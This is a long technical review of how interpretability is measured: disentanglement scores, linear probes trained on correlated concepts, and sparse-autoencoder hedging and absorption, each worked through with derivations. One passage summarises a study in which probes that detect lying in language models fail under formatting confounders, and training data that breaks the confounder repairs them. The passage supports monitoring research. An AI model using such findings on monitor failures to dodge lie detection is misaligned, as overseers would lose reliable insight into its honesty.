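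Joshi and colleagues propose four properties that a good score should have:

- If the formula for the features stays the same, the score does not change with the correlation between concepts.
- The score is 1 when the features recover every freely varying concept, and lower when one is missing.
- Extra features do not change the score if the concepts remain recoverable to the same grade.
- Features unrelated to the concepts have a score near 0.

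By their assessment, MCC has none of these properties. R² has the first and fourth, and partly has the second. D has the first, second and fourth only in part.

### Correlated concepts

The third row of the last table shows the first failure. Let z₁ and z₂ have variance 1 and correlation ρ, and let the features be

f₁ = z₁ + 0.5z₂

f₂ = 0.5z₁ + z₂

The covariance of z₁ and f₁ is 1 + 0.5ρ, and the variance of f₁ is 1.25 + ρ. So

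corr(z₁, f₁) = (1 + 0.5ρ) / √(1.25 + ρ)

By symmetry, z₂ and f₂ have the same correlation as z₁ and f₁. This is the best pairing, so the MCC equals that correlation, which is 1/√1.25 = 0.89 at ρ = 0 and 1.45/√2.15 = 0.99 at ρ = 0.9. The features are computed the same way in both cases, and raising z₂ by 1 while holding z₁ fixed still raises f₁ by 0.5. MCC is higher at ρ = 0.9 only because z₂ is strongly correlated with z₁, so mixing z₂ into f₁ hardly lowers the correlation between f₁ and z₁.

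In experiments with linear mixes, Joshi and colleagues observed false positives as high as 0.97, and the bias grew with the number of concepts. Negative correlation can have the same effect. In the example, MCC falls to its minimum of 0.87 at ρ = −0.5, then rises towards 1 as ρ approaches −1.

The exception is a feature that is the exact difference of two positively correlated concepts. The correlation between z₁ and z₁ − z₂ is √((1 − ρ)/2), which approaches 0 as ρ approaches 1, because the part that the concepts share cancels out. Joshi and colleagues derive the corresponding result for an exact sum as ρ approaches −1. The exception applies to the height and foot-length example, where the size and proportion latents are an exact sum and difference. At ρ = 0.8, these latents have correlations of 0.95 and 0.32 with their matched factors, so their MCC is 0.63, compared with 0.71 for the same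 mix of uncorrelated factors. Correlation can therefore raise or lower MCC, depending on how the latents mix the factors.

R² stays at 1 throughout the example because f₁ and f₂ together determine both concepts at any ρ below 1. R² is robust to correlation in this sense, but it would also be 1 for disentangled features, so it can't show whether the features are separate. D stays at 0.08 with an exact linear probe. Joshi and colleagues call D's collapse under mild mixing a false negative. That is fair if the aim is to recover the concepts up to a linear mix, but a low D is correct if the aim is one concept per feature. Even then, D would be more useful if it distinguished slight mixing from thorough mixing.

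Some researchers compute R² for one feature at a time, hoping to show that it predicts its own concept and no other. *The third pillar of causal analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains why this fails when concepts affect one another. If z₁ and z₂ have correlation ρ, a perfect copy of z₁ predicts z₂ with an R² of ρ², or 0.81 at ρ = 0.9. In the paper's simulation, a representation that tracked only the first of three causally related variables had R² values of 0.998, 0.75 and 0.80 for them. Mixing the other two variables into it lowered the values to 0.94, 0.54 and 0.66, so the mixed representation appeared less related to the unwanted variables than the clean one.

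Their alternative, T-MEX, tests whether a feature depends on a concept when all other concepts are held fixed. It counts the results that differ from the intended pattern, so lower is better. The clean representation averaged 0.12 mismatches and the contaminated one 2.00, as expected from the two added variables. In the hand calculation, predicting f₁ from both concepts at once likewise gives weights of 1 and 0.5 at every ρ below 1, so the contamination remains visible. As ρ approaches 1, however, the two concepts differ in fewer cases, so estimating the second weight takes more samples. The method also needs a label for every concept that might contaminate the feature.

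### Missing and redundant concepts

In another experiment, Joshi and colleagues started with ten independent concepts and a perfect feature for each, then removed the features one by one. MCC stayed at 1 even when only one feature was left, because they averaged only over matched pairs, and a concept whose feature has been removed has no pair. This is easy to fix by dividing by the total number of concepts, which would give 0.1 when one feature is left. R² fell in proportion to the number of concepts retained.

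R² is less dependable when the concepts are correlated. Suppose two concepts correlate at 0.9 and the features contain only the first. A regression still explains 81% of the variance in the second, and the average R² is 0.905. R² is therefore robust to correlation only when the features contain every concept.

Joshi and colleagues prove that D stays at 1 when features are dropped, but in their experiment it declines. The scaling of the importances may explain this conflict. If each concept's importances must add up to 1, as Eastwood and colleagues require, a single remaining feature gets an importance of 1 for all ten concepts, however badly it predicts nine of them, and D is 0. Without this rescaling, the nine badly predicted concepts have almost no weight, and D is close to 1. Informativeness falls in both cases, so any report of D should include it.

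A score should not fall when the dropped concept was redundant. If one concept is the cube of another, R² and D correctly stay near 1 after its feature is removed, because a flexible probe can compute it from the other. But when the dropped concept depended jointly on two others, as voltage does on current and resistance, all the scores fell in the experiments. Redundancy also lowers D when nothing is missing. A flexible probe can predict z₁ from a feature for z₁³ and vice versa, so each feature appears to serve both concepts, and D falls below 1 even for a perfect featurizer. An exact linear probe avoids this because each concept is a multiple of its own feature.

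### More features than concepts

SAEs typically have thousands of features, while an experimenter may have labels for only a few concepts. With twice as many features as concepts, the scores could still distinguish entangled features from disentangled ones. Joshi and colleagues then raised the ratio to 10 features per concept.

When every feature was a linear mix of all the concepts, D rose from about 0.42 at a ratio of 1.5 to about 0.80 at 10. The added features were just as mixed as the old ones, so the increase is a false positive. Plausibly, a few of the many random mixes come close to a single concept, and the probe can rely on those.

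Joshi and colleagues next encoded each concept in several features that served no other concept. When a concept had two features, they were the sine and cosine of its value. When it had more, each feature covered one interval of the concept's range, much as in feature splitting. MCC fell from about 0.85 with two features per concept to about 0.65 with ten, while D stayed near 1. They count the fall as a false negative because each concept can still be fully recovered from its own group of features. A user who plans to monitor or steer a single feature might disagree, since no single feature tracks the whole concept. D and completeness together describe this case better than MCC does.

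R² also collapsed in the experiments when the features were nonlinear functions of the concepts and the extra features combined several concepts, although the paper's overview calls it robust to extra features. All the scores stayed stable only when the extra features were rescaled copies of the existing ones.

### Scores for pure noise

A featurizer that outputs random numbers should score 0. MCC instead takes the best match from many candidates, and some random features will correlate with a concept by chance. With n samples, the correlation between two unrelated variables has a standard deviation of about 1/√n. The largest of m such correlations grows roughly as

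√(2 log m / n)

where log is the natural logarithm. This is the noise floor of MCC when features far outnumber concepts.

Joshi and colleagues report an MCC of 0.83 for pure noise with half as many features as samples. The figure comes from a tiny dataset, so it is less alarming than it sounds for language models, where features often outnumber samples. The paper does not state the sample size, but its appendix lists the growth law's values next to the observed scores. Those values all fit ten features, which implies 20 samples for the 0.83. Even 20 samples seem too many to explain the result, because the law gives only 0.48 at that size and the largest of ten chance correlations would average about 0.4. An MCC near 0.83 would need only about four samples. A held-out fifth of the data would contain that many, although the paper mentions such a split only for scores that train a probe.

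For 400 samples, the law gives a floor of 0.20 with 4,096 features and 0.24 with an SAE's 65,536. A floor of this size can make a weak feature look meaningful, but it cannot explain an MCC of 0.9. Joshi and colleagues nevertheless recommend distrusting MCC whenever m/n exceeds 0.1, and say this ratio governs the inflation. But by their own formula, the same ratio can give different floors: 0.21 for ten features with 100 samples, and 0.04 for 1,000 features with 10,000 samples. The formula also assumes that chance correlations are roughly normal, which may fail for rare concepts and for SAE features that are active on only a few inputs. They also recommend computing the same score for random features with the same m, d and n and reporting it alongside, which does not rely on the formula. For an SAE, the random features should also be as sparse as the real ones.

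R² stayed near 0 for noise because its regression is tested on inputs it was not trained on. MCC can also be scored on held-out data. In the ICE-BeeM experiments on real images, Khemakhem and colleagues learned the pairing on one half of the test data and computed the correlations on the other. A feature matched by luck in the first half has no advantage in the second. With 200 samples for scoring, the average absolute correlation of a fixed random pair is only about 0.06, regardless of the number of candidates. Splitting the data doesn't correct for correlated concepts, though. If z₁ and z₂ are correlated in both halves, the mixed features from the earlier example have an MCC of 0.99 in both.

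### Which score fits which question

| Question | Score | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Does each concept have one feature that tracks it? | MCC | Score on data where the concepts are independent, and not on the data used for matching |
| Can a simple probe recover the concepts from all features together? | R², or I and E | Check each concept separately, since a missing one can be predicted from a correlated one |
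| Does each feature serve only one concept? | D | Report I and the type of probe as well |
| Is a concept spread over several features? | C | Count the features too if there are thousands |
| Does a feature still depend on other concepts when its own is held fixed? | T-MEX | Label every concept that might interfere, and use at least several hundred samples |

For correlated concepts, Joshi and colleagues recommend R². It is a good measure of whether the information is present and can be extracted linearly, but it doesn't show whether the concepts have separate features, since it is the same for separate and mixed ones. Where experimenters can generate the inputs, a better remedy is to score the features on a balanced dataset, even if the featurizer was trained on a correlated one. The mixed features above then have an MCC of 0.89 rather than 0.99. That is still high, so experimenters should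 also report each feature's correlation with the other concept, which is 0.45 here.

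## Linear probes trained on concepts that occur together

Balanced test data can reveal that a feature mixes two concepts, but the mixing happens during training. A short calculation shows how much of a correlated concept ends up in a linear probe's direction. This amount depends heavily on the training method, and the probe's accuracy on data like its training set is a poor measure of it.

### A probe for one of two correlated concepts

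Suppose each restaurant review is positive or negative about the service (a = ±1) and about the food (b = ±1). Both concepts are balanced, so each value occurs in half of the reviews, and their correlation is ρ. The network stores them along orthogonal directions u and v of length 1, with noise of variance s in every direction:

x = au + bv + noise

A probe for service should ideally have the direction u. But in reviews with good service, b averages ρ, and in reviews with bad service it averages −ρ. The difference in means is therefore 2u + 2ρv, which is proportional to

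u + ρv

At ρ = 0.9, the food direction gets almost as much weight as the service direction.

A least-squares probe, which minimises the squared error in predicting a, does better. It can use two measurements. The projection x·u equals a plus noise, so its error variance is s. The projection x·v equals b plus noise, and b is itself ρa plus a remainder of variance 1 − ρ² that is uncorrelated with a. Dividing x·v by ρ thus gives a second estimate of a, with error variance (1 − ρ² + s)/ρ². The best linear combination weights each estimate by the inverse of its error variance. This makes the probe's direction proportional to

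u + rv, where r = ρs / (1 + s − ρ²)

When the concepts are uncorrelated in the test data, the correlation between the probe's output and a is 1/√((1 + s)(1 + r²)). The table gives the results for s = 0.1.

| Training correlation ρ | r (least squares) | Least squares, data like the training set | Least squares, uncorrelated data | Difference in means, uncorrelated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
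| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The damage to the least-squares probe stays small until ρ is close to 1, because b only helps to average out noise. While 1 − ρ² is much larger than s, the two concepts differ too often for b to be a useful second measurement of a. Once 1 − ρ² shrinks to about the size of s, r rises steeply. It reaches 0.5 at ρ ≈ 0.95, and at ρ = 1 the two measurements are equally good. The test correlation also depends on the square of r, so even r = 0.31 lowers it only slightly. But steering depends on r itself, so adding the direction of a probe with r = 0.31 to an activation moves it 0.31 units along v for every unit along u.

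When the concepts are noisier, r becomes large at lower values of ρ. With s = 1, r is 0.29 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.76 at ρ = 0.9, and as s grows further, r approaches ρ. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) simulated nearly the same model in 256 dimensions with strong noise. At a training correlation of 0.8, flipping b changed the output of every standard type of probe about 0.75 times as much as flipping a did, which corresponds to r ≈ 0.75.

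Accuracy on data like the training set makes the problem even harder to see than correlation does. If the noise is normally distributed, the difference-in-means probe for ρ = 0.9 classifies 98% of reviews in such data correctly. Its accuracy is 80% on balanced data and only 59% on reviews in which food and service disagree. These reviews make up 5% of the original data, so errors on them barely lower the 98% figure.

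### Contamination without noise

In this calculation, a least-squares probe with no noise has r = 0 at any ρ below 1. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, had already proved that other probes can go wrong even without noise. Their proof covers max-margin classifiers, which place the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples. When the concept has its own coordinates in the activation and these suffice for 100% accuracy, such a probe will still use the other coordinates if they also separate the two classes among the examples nearest to the boundary.

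For example, suppose the first coordinate encodes gender and the second encodes profession. One class contains the points (1, 0.5) and (3, −0.5), and the other contains (−1, −0.5) and (−3, 0.5). The direction (1, 0) uses only gender and leaves the nearest points at a distance of 1 from the boundary. Tilting it to (1, 0.5) increases that distance to 1.12. The tilt brings the two outer points closer to the boundary, but they are still 2.46 away, so they don't affect the minimum distance. The second coordinate already has the same average in both classes, so balancing its average across classes would not have prevented the tilt.

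The result also applies to logistic regression without regularisation, which approaches the max-margin solution if a linear boundary can separate the training data perfectly. Such a boundary usually exists when the data has thousands of dimensions and only a hundred examples.

Kumar and colleagues mainly studied methods that delete a concept by repeatedly training a probe and projecting out its direction. If that direction is tilted towards a correlated concept, the projection damages that concept too. In one experiment, they used such a method to delete negation from the activations of a classifier that recognised contradictions between sentences without relying on negation words. Whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the negation probe's data, the classifier's performance eventually fell to chance.

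### Probes for horses and cars

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) examined how far ordinary probes rely on such correlations, using ResNet50, a standard image classifier. They trained probes for 148 kinds of object, such as horses, cars and buildings, each on 50 images with the object and 50 without, and tested them on 200 other images.

They also trained a second probe for each object, using only images without that object. For horses, they collected horseless images that the first probe had misclassified as containing horses, and trained the second probe to distinguish these from other horseless images. When tested on detecting the objects themselves, the second probes averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the first probes. The average cosine similarity between an object's two probe directions was 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the probes for sinks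 and toilets.

The experiment alone does not establish Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' conclusion that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations. The false positives are images selected for their high scores on the first probe. Suppose that probe had the right direction u and made mistakes only because of noise. Its false positives would still have unusually high values along u, and a second probe trained on them would recover u. High accuracy and high similarity would follow without any spurious correlation. A false positive may also share real parts with the object, as a cow shares four legs with a horse.

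Their other evidence is more direct. Images that strongly activated the car probe contained roads, vegetation and buildings. The building probe often relied on the upper corners of the image, perhaps as a sign of sky. The paper proposes three ways to measure such dependence:

- Hard accuracy is the accuracy after random backgrounds without the object have replaced the original ones.
- The segmentation score is the share of the evidence for the object that comes from the image region containing it.
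- Augmentation robustness measures how little the output moves when an image is flipped, turned grey, made noisy or given a new background.

The paper also compares training methods. A segmentation probe is trained to match a mask that marks the object's location, and a mixed probe averages the segmentation probe's direction with that of an ordinary classifier. Any of the probes can also use the same weight everywhere in the image, so position has no effect.

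| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Difference in means | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Segmentation | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Classifier, ignoring position | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Mixed, ignoring position | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| Segmentation, ignoring position | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.23 |

Chance is 0.5, so the ordinary classifier loses most of its advantage over guessing when the background changes. Part of the drop may occur because the edited images look artificial. The better methods recover little of the drop, and masks are available only for objects with a location. Extra training data helped the classifiers but not the difference in means. This fits the calculation above, in which more data reduces the noise in u + ρv but leaves ρ unchanged.

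### The case for probes

Despite these faults, probes are hard to beat at detecting labelled concepts. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes with classifiers built on SAE features. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page, and activations from Google's Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text. For an SAE probe, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between the classes and trained a logistic regression on them. The alternatives were logistic regression on the raw activations and four other standard classifiers.

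Reporting only the best of many SAEs would have favoured the SAEs unfairly. So the researchers imitated someone who chooses one method per task from a set, using validation data, and tested whether adding SAE probes to the set improved results on separate test data. They measured AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance.

With ample, balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to help more under difficult conditions, where a ready-made list of concepts might compensate for poor data. They tested four:

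- Scarce data, with between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- Class imbalance, with positives making up between 5% and 95% of the examples.
- Label noise, with up to half of the training labels flipped.
- Distribution shift, with eight tasks whose test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language.

SAE probes brought no meaningful average gain under the first two conditions. Under the other two, validation data would have been misleading, so the researchers compared one SAE probe with logistic regression. Logistic regression did better on average. In one case of distribution shift, a feature for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French translations, because it did not respond to the French phrase.

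An earlier positive result for SAE probes used each feature's highest value across all tokens, rather than its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 of their tasks, SAE probes won 19.6% of the comparisons, up from 2.2%. The figure fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes also used all tokens, through a learned weighting. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, warns against attributing every disagreement in this literature to pooling across tokens, since the studies also differ in features, classifiers and baselines.

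These results are strong for prediction, but they provide little evidence about disentanglement, because a probe with r = 0.31 would have done very well in most of these tests. The shifted tasks come closest to testing separation, but they mostly changed the language or form of the text and did not systematically break a correlation between two labelled concepts. The study therefore justifies preferring ordinary probes for detecting known concepts, but it does not establish that their directions are more disentangled than those of SAE features.

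### Finding only what someone thought to label

Defenders of SAEs reply that the comparison tests them on the wrong task. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that training a probe requires specifying the concept first. Someone who wants to know which properties of a headline attract readers needs a list of candidate properties before training probes, and an SAE can supply that list. They also find it unsurprising that SAEs do worse than probes at detecting concepts, because an SAE's features contain only information already in the activation.

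Kantamneni and colleagues found examples that support both sides. In a dataset of texts written by humans and by ChatGPT, a single SAE feature distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82, although it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts more often ended in a space. The SAE revealed this difference, which nobody had labelled. But when the researchers ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, the probe was also most active on punctuation.

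A probe can reveal an unexpected confounder only if someone inspects what activates it, and a single direction may combine several confounders. An SAE provides many separate features as candidate confounders, often with descriptions written by another language model. These descriptions still need checking, because one feature identified Italian concepts with an AUC of 0.989 although its description referred to the names of researchers.

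The reply is right about discovery, which also matters for contamination. An experimenter has to think of b before removing it from a probe for a. If an SAE has a separate feature for b, the experimenter could find b among the SAE's features, then label it and train a better probe.

### Balanced data, contrast pairs and their limits

The most direct remedy is to train on all four combinations of a and b equally often. Then ρ is zero, and both directions in the calculation reduce to u. If there are too few examples of the rare combinations for that, the experimenter can compute the difference in means separately for reviews with good food and reviews with bad food, then average the two. Each difference is 2u, so the average is also 2u at any ρ below 1, but the estimate becomes noisy when one combination is very rare.

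Klein tested balancing on two language models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters. One set of probes distinguished biographies of surgeons from those of nurses, with gender as the confounder. Klein edited only the gendered words in each test biography and measured how far the probe's output moved, as a share of the gap between the two professions. When gender matched the usual pattern in 90% of the training biographies (ρ = 0.8), the outputs of probes with statistically equivalent AUCs moved by 9% to 42% of the gap. With balanced training data, the average shift was no more than 8% of the gap.

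Balancing worked less well on restaurant reviews, where editing the opinion of the food still moved the service score of some probes by up to 28% of the gap. One reason is that the food and service directions overlapped strongly, with cosine similarities of 0.65 to 0.83, while the calculation above assumed they were orthogonal. A probe can still tilt away from one overlapping direction, as in Marks and Tegmark's argument about truth, but this may be impossible when there are more concepts than dimensions. For example, if three concept directions lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, no direction in the plane responds to one and ignores the other two. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) shows that when concepts outnumber dimensions, linear probes can fail on concept combinations absent from their training data.

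When the training data cannot be balanced, labels for the confounder still help. For the biographies, the probe with the best validation AUC shifted by 22% of the gap in the smaller model. Choosing the probe that did best on male nurses and female surgeons lowered this to 13%. Adding probes trained with the gender direction projected out lowered it to 3%, and AUC fell by only 0.002. On the restaurant reviews, the same steps lowered the shift from 69% to 54% and then 34%, so a large part of the contamination remained.

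Another remedy is to use contrast pairs that differ only in a, so b cancels out at any ρ. A few pairs may be enough. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found that a difference in means from a balanced set reached 89% of its eventual alignment with two items and 97% with eight. But this only shows that the estimate converges quickly, and it will converge to the wrong direction if the pairs also differ in b.

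*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) shows that this is easy to overlook. Lu paired a correct and an incorrect answer by the same model to the same question, which removes anything specific to the question. But the model usually judged the correct answer to be correct. When Lu tested the resulting direction on cases in which the model's judgement was wrong, it followed the judgement rather than the truth in all eight transfers between mathematics and film questions. Lu then averaged over all four combinations of truth and judgement, as in the restaurant example. The judgement direction transferred between the two subjects, but the truth direction scored below chance in every case, so removing a confounder does not guarantee that a general direction for the intended concept is left.

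Adding examples that break a known correlation has worked better for lie detection. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested existing probes on questions in which the true answer violated a formatting instruction and the false one obeyed it. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, eight of nine earlier probes ranked the answers the wrong way round, with AUCs below 0.4. One of the eight, built from a single contrast pair (the answers "yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?"), had an AUC of 0.05. The ninth probe had an AUC of 0.96 on these questions but ranked answers the wrong way round on other tests.

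von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on simple true and false statements, and added questions that the model had instructions to answer falsely. Truth and obedience now conflicted in part of the training data. The new probe had an AUC of 1.00 on the formatting test, compared with 0.11 for a similar probe without the added questions. It also improved from 0.89 to 0.98 on true and false answers placed in the mouths of characters such as flat-earthers, which were not in its training data. The researchers had designed the training data around the confounders in their tests, so the perfect score is less surprising than the improvement on characters. They also found a warning in another model, Gemma 4. One earlier probe was nearly perfect on all three of their confounder tests there, yet had an AUC of only 0.17 on the characters, so it probably depended on some further confounder that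 they had not identified.

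## Sparse autoencoders trained on known, correlated features

Correlated labels make a probe mix concepts, and correlation also affects SAEs, even though they are trained without labels. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers build synthetic activations from directions they have chosen and check whether an SAE recovers those directions. In these experiments, correlated features cause two faults, called hedging and absorption, and reducing one tends to worsen the other.

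### One SAE feature for two true features

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) first trained an SAE with only one feature on data with two true features, u and v, which were perpendicular directions of length 1. Each activation was 0, u, v or u + v. The SAE could not represent both features. Ideally it would represent u, which was present in 25% of inputs, and ignore v. The researchers varied how often v occurred with and without u.

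| Condition | v present when u is present | v present when u is absent | ρ | Direction the SAE learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | 0 | u |
| Hierarchical | 20% | 0% | 0.40 | u plus some v |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | 0.13 | u plus some v, if the sparsity penalty was weak |
| Anticorrelated | 10% | 20% | −0.11 | u minus some v |

Chanin and colleagues call this mixing hedging. A correlation of 0.13 was enough to cause it.

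The difference in means explains the pattern. Suppose the SAE feature equals 1 when u is present and 0 otherwise. To minimise the squared error, the decoder's constant term must equal the average activation without u, and the feature's direction must equal the average with u minus the average without it:

u + [P(v | u) − P(v | not u)] v

The weight on v is 0, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1 in the four conditions. An SAE that is too narrow thus makes the same mistake as a difference-in-means probe, even though it is trained without labels. In the independent condition, Chanin and colleagues observed the predicted constant term of 0.2v.

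In practice the encoder tilts towards v as well, which makes the mixing slightly stronger. To study this, they simplified the hierarchical case. The encoder and decoder shared one direction of length 1, there was no constant term, and v occurred only together with u. They plotted the loss for different directions, but the minimum can also be found by hand. Let u occur alone with probability p and with v with probability q, and let the SAE's direction lie at an angle θ from u towards v. The SAE replaces each activation with its projection onto that direction. The squared error is sin²θ for u alone. The activation u + v has squared length 2 and a projection of cos θ + sin θ, so its squared error is 2 − (cos θ + sin θ)² = 1 − sin 2θ. The expected error is

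E(θ) = p sin²θ + q(1 − sin 2θ)

and setting its derivative to zero gives

tan 2θ = 2q/p

If u occurs alone in 30% of inputs and with v in 10%, the best angle is about 17 degrees. With the frequencies swapped, it is about 40 degrees, close to the 45 degrees where the feature would follow both equally. In the first case, tilting the direction lowers the expected error from 0.10 to 0.07. It raises the error for u alone from 0 to 0.08, but lowers the error for u + v from 1 to 0.45. Tilting helps because squared error penalises one large error more than several small ones. For the hierarchical condition in the table, the formula gives 13 degrees, or 0.24 times as much v as u, which is close to the ratio of about a quarter that Chanin and colleagues measured.

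A stronger sparsity penalty does not fix the hierarchical case. Since v never occurs without u, a feature that includes some v is active on the same inputs as one that includes none. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1, the best angle in the 30% and 10% example moves less than a fifth of a degree, away from u. The penalty does not help in the anticorrelated condition either, because subtracting some v never makes the feature active on more inputs. It helps only in the positively correlated condition, where v sometimes occurs alone and a mixed feature would be active on those inputs too. In that condition, the SAE hedged with a coefficient of 0.001 but not with 0.1.

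Adding a second SAE feature eliminated hedging in both the positively correlated and anticorrelated conditions, even with a weak penalty, so these conditions only require a wide enough SAE. In the hierarchical condition, however, the second feature replaced hedging with absorption.

### Absorption

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with four features on data with four true features. When the true features were independent, the SAE recovered all of them. The researchers then made one true feature, v (the child), occur only when another, u (the parent), was present. The SAE's feature for u no longer activated when v was present, and its feature for v took on the direction u + v.

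Their proof uses a number δ between 0 (no absorption) and 1 (full absorption). The encoder directions are u − δv and v, and the decoder directions are u and v + δu. For the activation u + v, the two features have the values 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is

(1 − δ)u + (v + δu) = u + v

The reconstruction is perfect at every δ, but the sparsity penalty for this input is 2 − δ, so training favours full absorption (δ = 1). The proof allows the direction v + δu to be longer than 1. If it is rescaled to length 1, as is usual in SAEs, the penalty becomes 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²). As δ rises from 0 to 1, this penalty falls from 2 to 1.41 instead of to 1, so training still favours absorption. Absorption also helps a Top-K SAE, because it frees one of the k active features for something else.

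In the earlier example of two perpendicular directions, sparsity favoured a mixed pair only if the concepts occurred together often enough. A hierarchy has no such threshold. Absorption lowers the penalty however rare v is, with no offsetting increase, because v never has to be represented without u.

Absorption can also be partial. When v occurred without u in 5% of its appearances, the feature for u had a value of 0.67 on inputs with both and 1 on inputs with u alone. A user who checked only whether the feature was active would not notice the change.

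Language has many such hierarchies. For example, every occurrence of the word "short" is also a word that starts with S. Chanin and colleagues gave Google's Gemma-2-2B a few examples of words and their first letters, then asked for the first letter of another word. They trained a probe for each letter on the activations at that word and compared the probes with SAE features from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs.

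In one SAE, feature 6510 appeared to detect words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. F1 combines precision, the share of a feature's activations that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases it finds. Feature 6510 did not activate on "short", but feature 1085, which responds to variants of that word, did. Feature 1085's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the similarity for feature 6510. But it activated about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction to the activation.

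The model also used this information. Setting feature 1085 to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than removing any other feature. After the researchers removed the component of feature 1085 along the probe's direction, setting the feature to zero no longer had a significant effect.

To measure how common this is, they looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the main features for the letter. They counted a word as a case of absorption if a single feature outside this group, aligned with the probe, had a much larger effect on the answer than any other. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including some trained on two other language models, and was more frequent in wider and sparser SAEs. The count is probably too low, since it leaves out partial absorption and absorption by several features at once. Absorption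 is a serious problem for anyone who wants a feature to detect every instance of, say, deception, because inspecting the inputs that activate a feature does not show which inputs it misses.

### How the two faults differ

| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Reconstruction error | Sparsity |
| Required relation between u and v | Any correlation | v occurs only, or almost only, with u |
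| SAE features available | One for both | One for each |
| Worse in | Narrow SAEs | Wide SAEs |
| Encoder of the u feature | Gains some v if the correlation is positive | Loses some v |
| Decoder of the u feature | Gains some v if the correlation is positive | Stays the same |
| Decoder of the v feature | There is no v feature | Gains some u |

A hedged feature is therefore worse both for detecting u and for steering with it. An absorbed feature misses cases of u, but it can still be used for steering because its decoder direction is still u. With absorption, the v feature has the unclean direction, so steering with it also adds u.

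Comparing a feature's encoder with its decoder can help detect absorption, but it cannot rule out hedging. *HiPACE* (2026) made this comparison for 50 families of related words in a small language model, Pythia-160M. The median cosine similarity was 0.94, and the paper concludes that hedging did not cause the unexpected failure of its pre-registered proxy for absorption. But hedging tilts the encoder and decoder in the same direction, so a hedged feature would also have high similarity. The measurement is better evidence against strong absorption, since full absorption of one child in the example above would lower the similarity to 0.71.

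### The Matryoshka compromise

Matryoshka SAEs, named after the Russian nesting dolls, are designed to prevent absorption. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the features in a fixed order and train several nested SAEs at once. In their main experiment, the first 2,048 features must reconstruct the activation on their own, and so must the first 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and finally all 65,536. The loss is the sum of the squared errors:

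loss = ‖x − x̂₂₀₄₈‖² + ‖x − x̂₆₁₄₄‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₆₅₅₃₆‖²

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features. General concepts tend to end up in the early features, because those features have to reconstruct as much as possible without the later ones.

This discourages absorption, which increases the inner reconstruction error. Suppose the innermost level contains only the feature for u, and the feature for v comes later. If absorption leaves the u feature inactive on the input u + v, the inner reconstruction is zero and its squared error is 2. If the u feature is active with a value of 1, the error is only 1.

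On Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. BatchTopK is a version of Top-K that limits the average number of active features across a batch, so the number can vary between inputs. On average, the Matryoshka SAE needed one feature per first letter and the BatchTopK SAE needed three. The Matryoshka SAE reconstructed the activations slightly less well, explaining 70% of their variance compared with 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. Neuronpedia's *SAEBench*, a collection of tests for SAEs, found that absorption grew worse with size in every earlier type of SAE tested, but not in Matryoshka SAEs.

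*Feature Hedging* points out that the part of the loss that prevents absorption in this remedy also causes hedging. The innermost level is itself a narrow SAE. In the example, it has one feature for two correlated true features, so its error is lowest when that feature tilts towards v. First-letter tests cannot detect hedging because they measure only absorption and splitting.

Absorption subtracts some of the child feature from the parent feature's encoder and hedging adds some, so the two faults can partly cancel. Chanin and colleagues therefore multiplied the loss of the inner level by a weight β, which is 0 in an ordinary SAE and 1 in a standard Matryoshka SAE. In an experiment with one parent and three children, each present in 15% of the parent's inputs, β = 0.25 gave almost perfect features. When the children had frequencies of 2%, 20% and 50%, no single weight suited all three. The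 best compromise was β = 0.17, which left slight absorption of the rarest child and slight hedging with the most common one.

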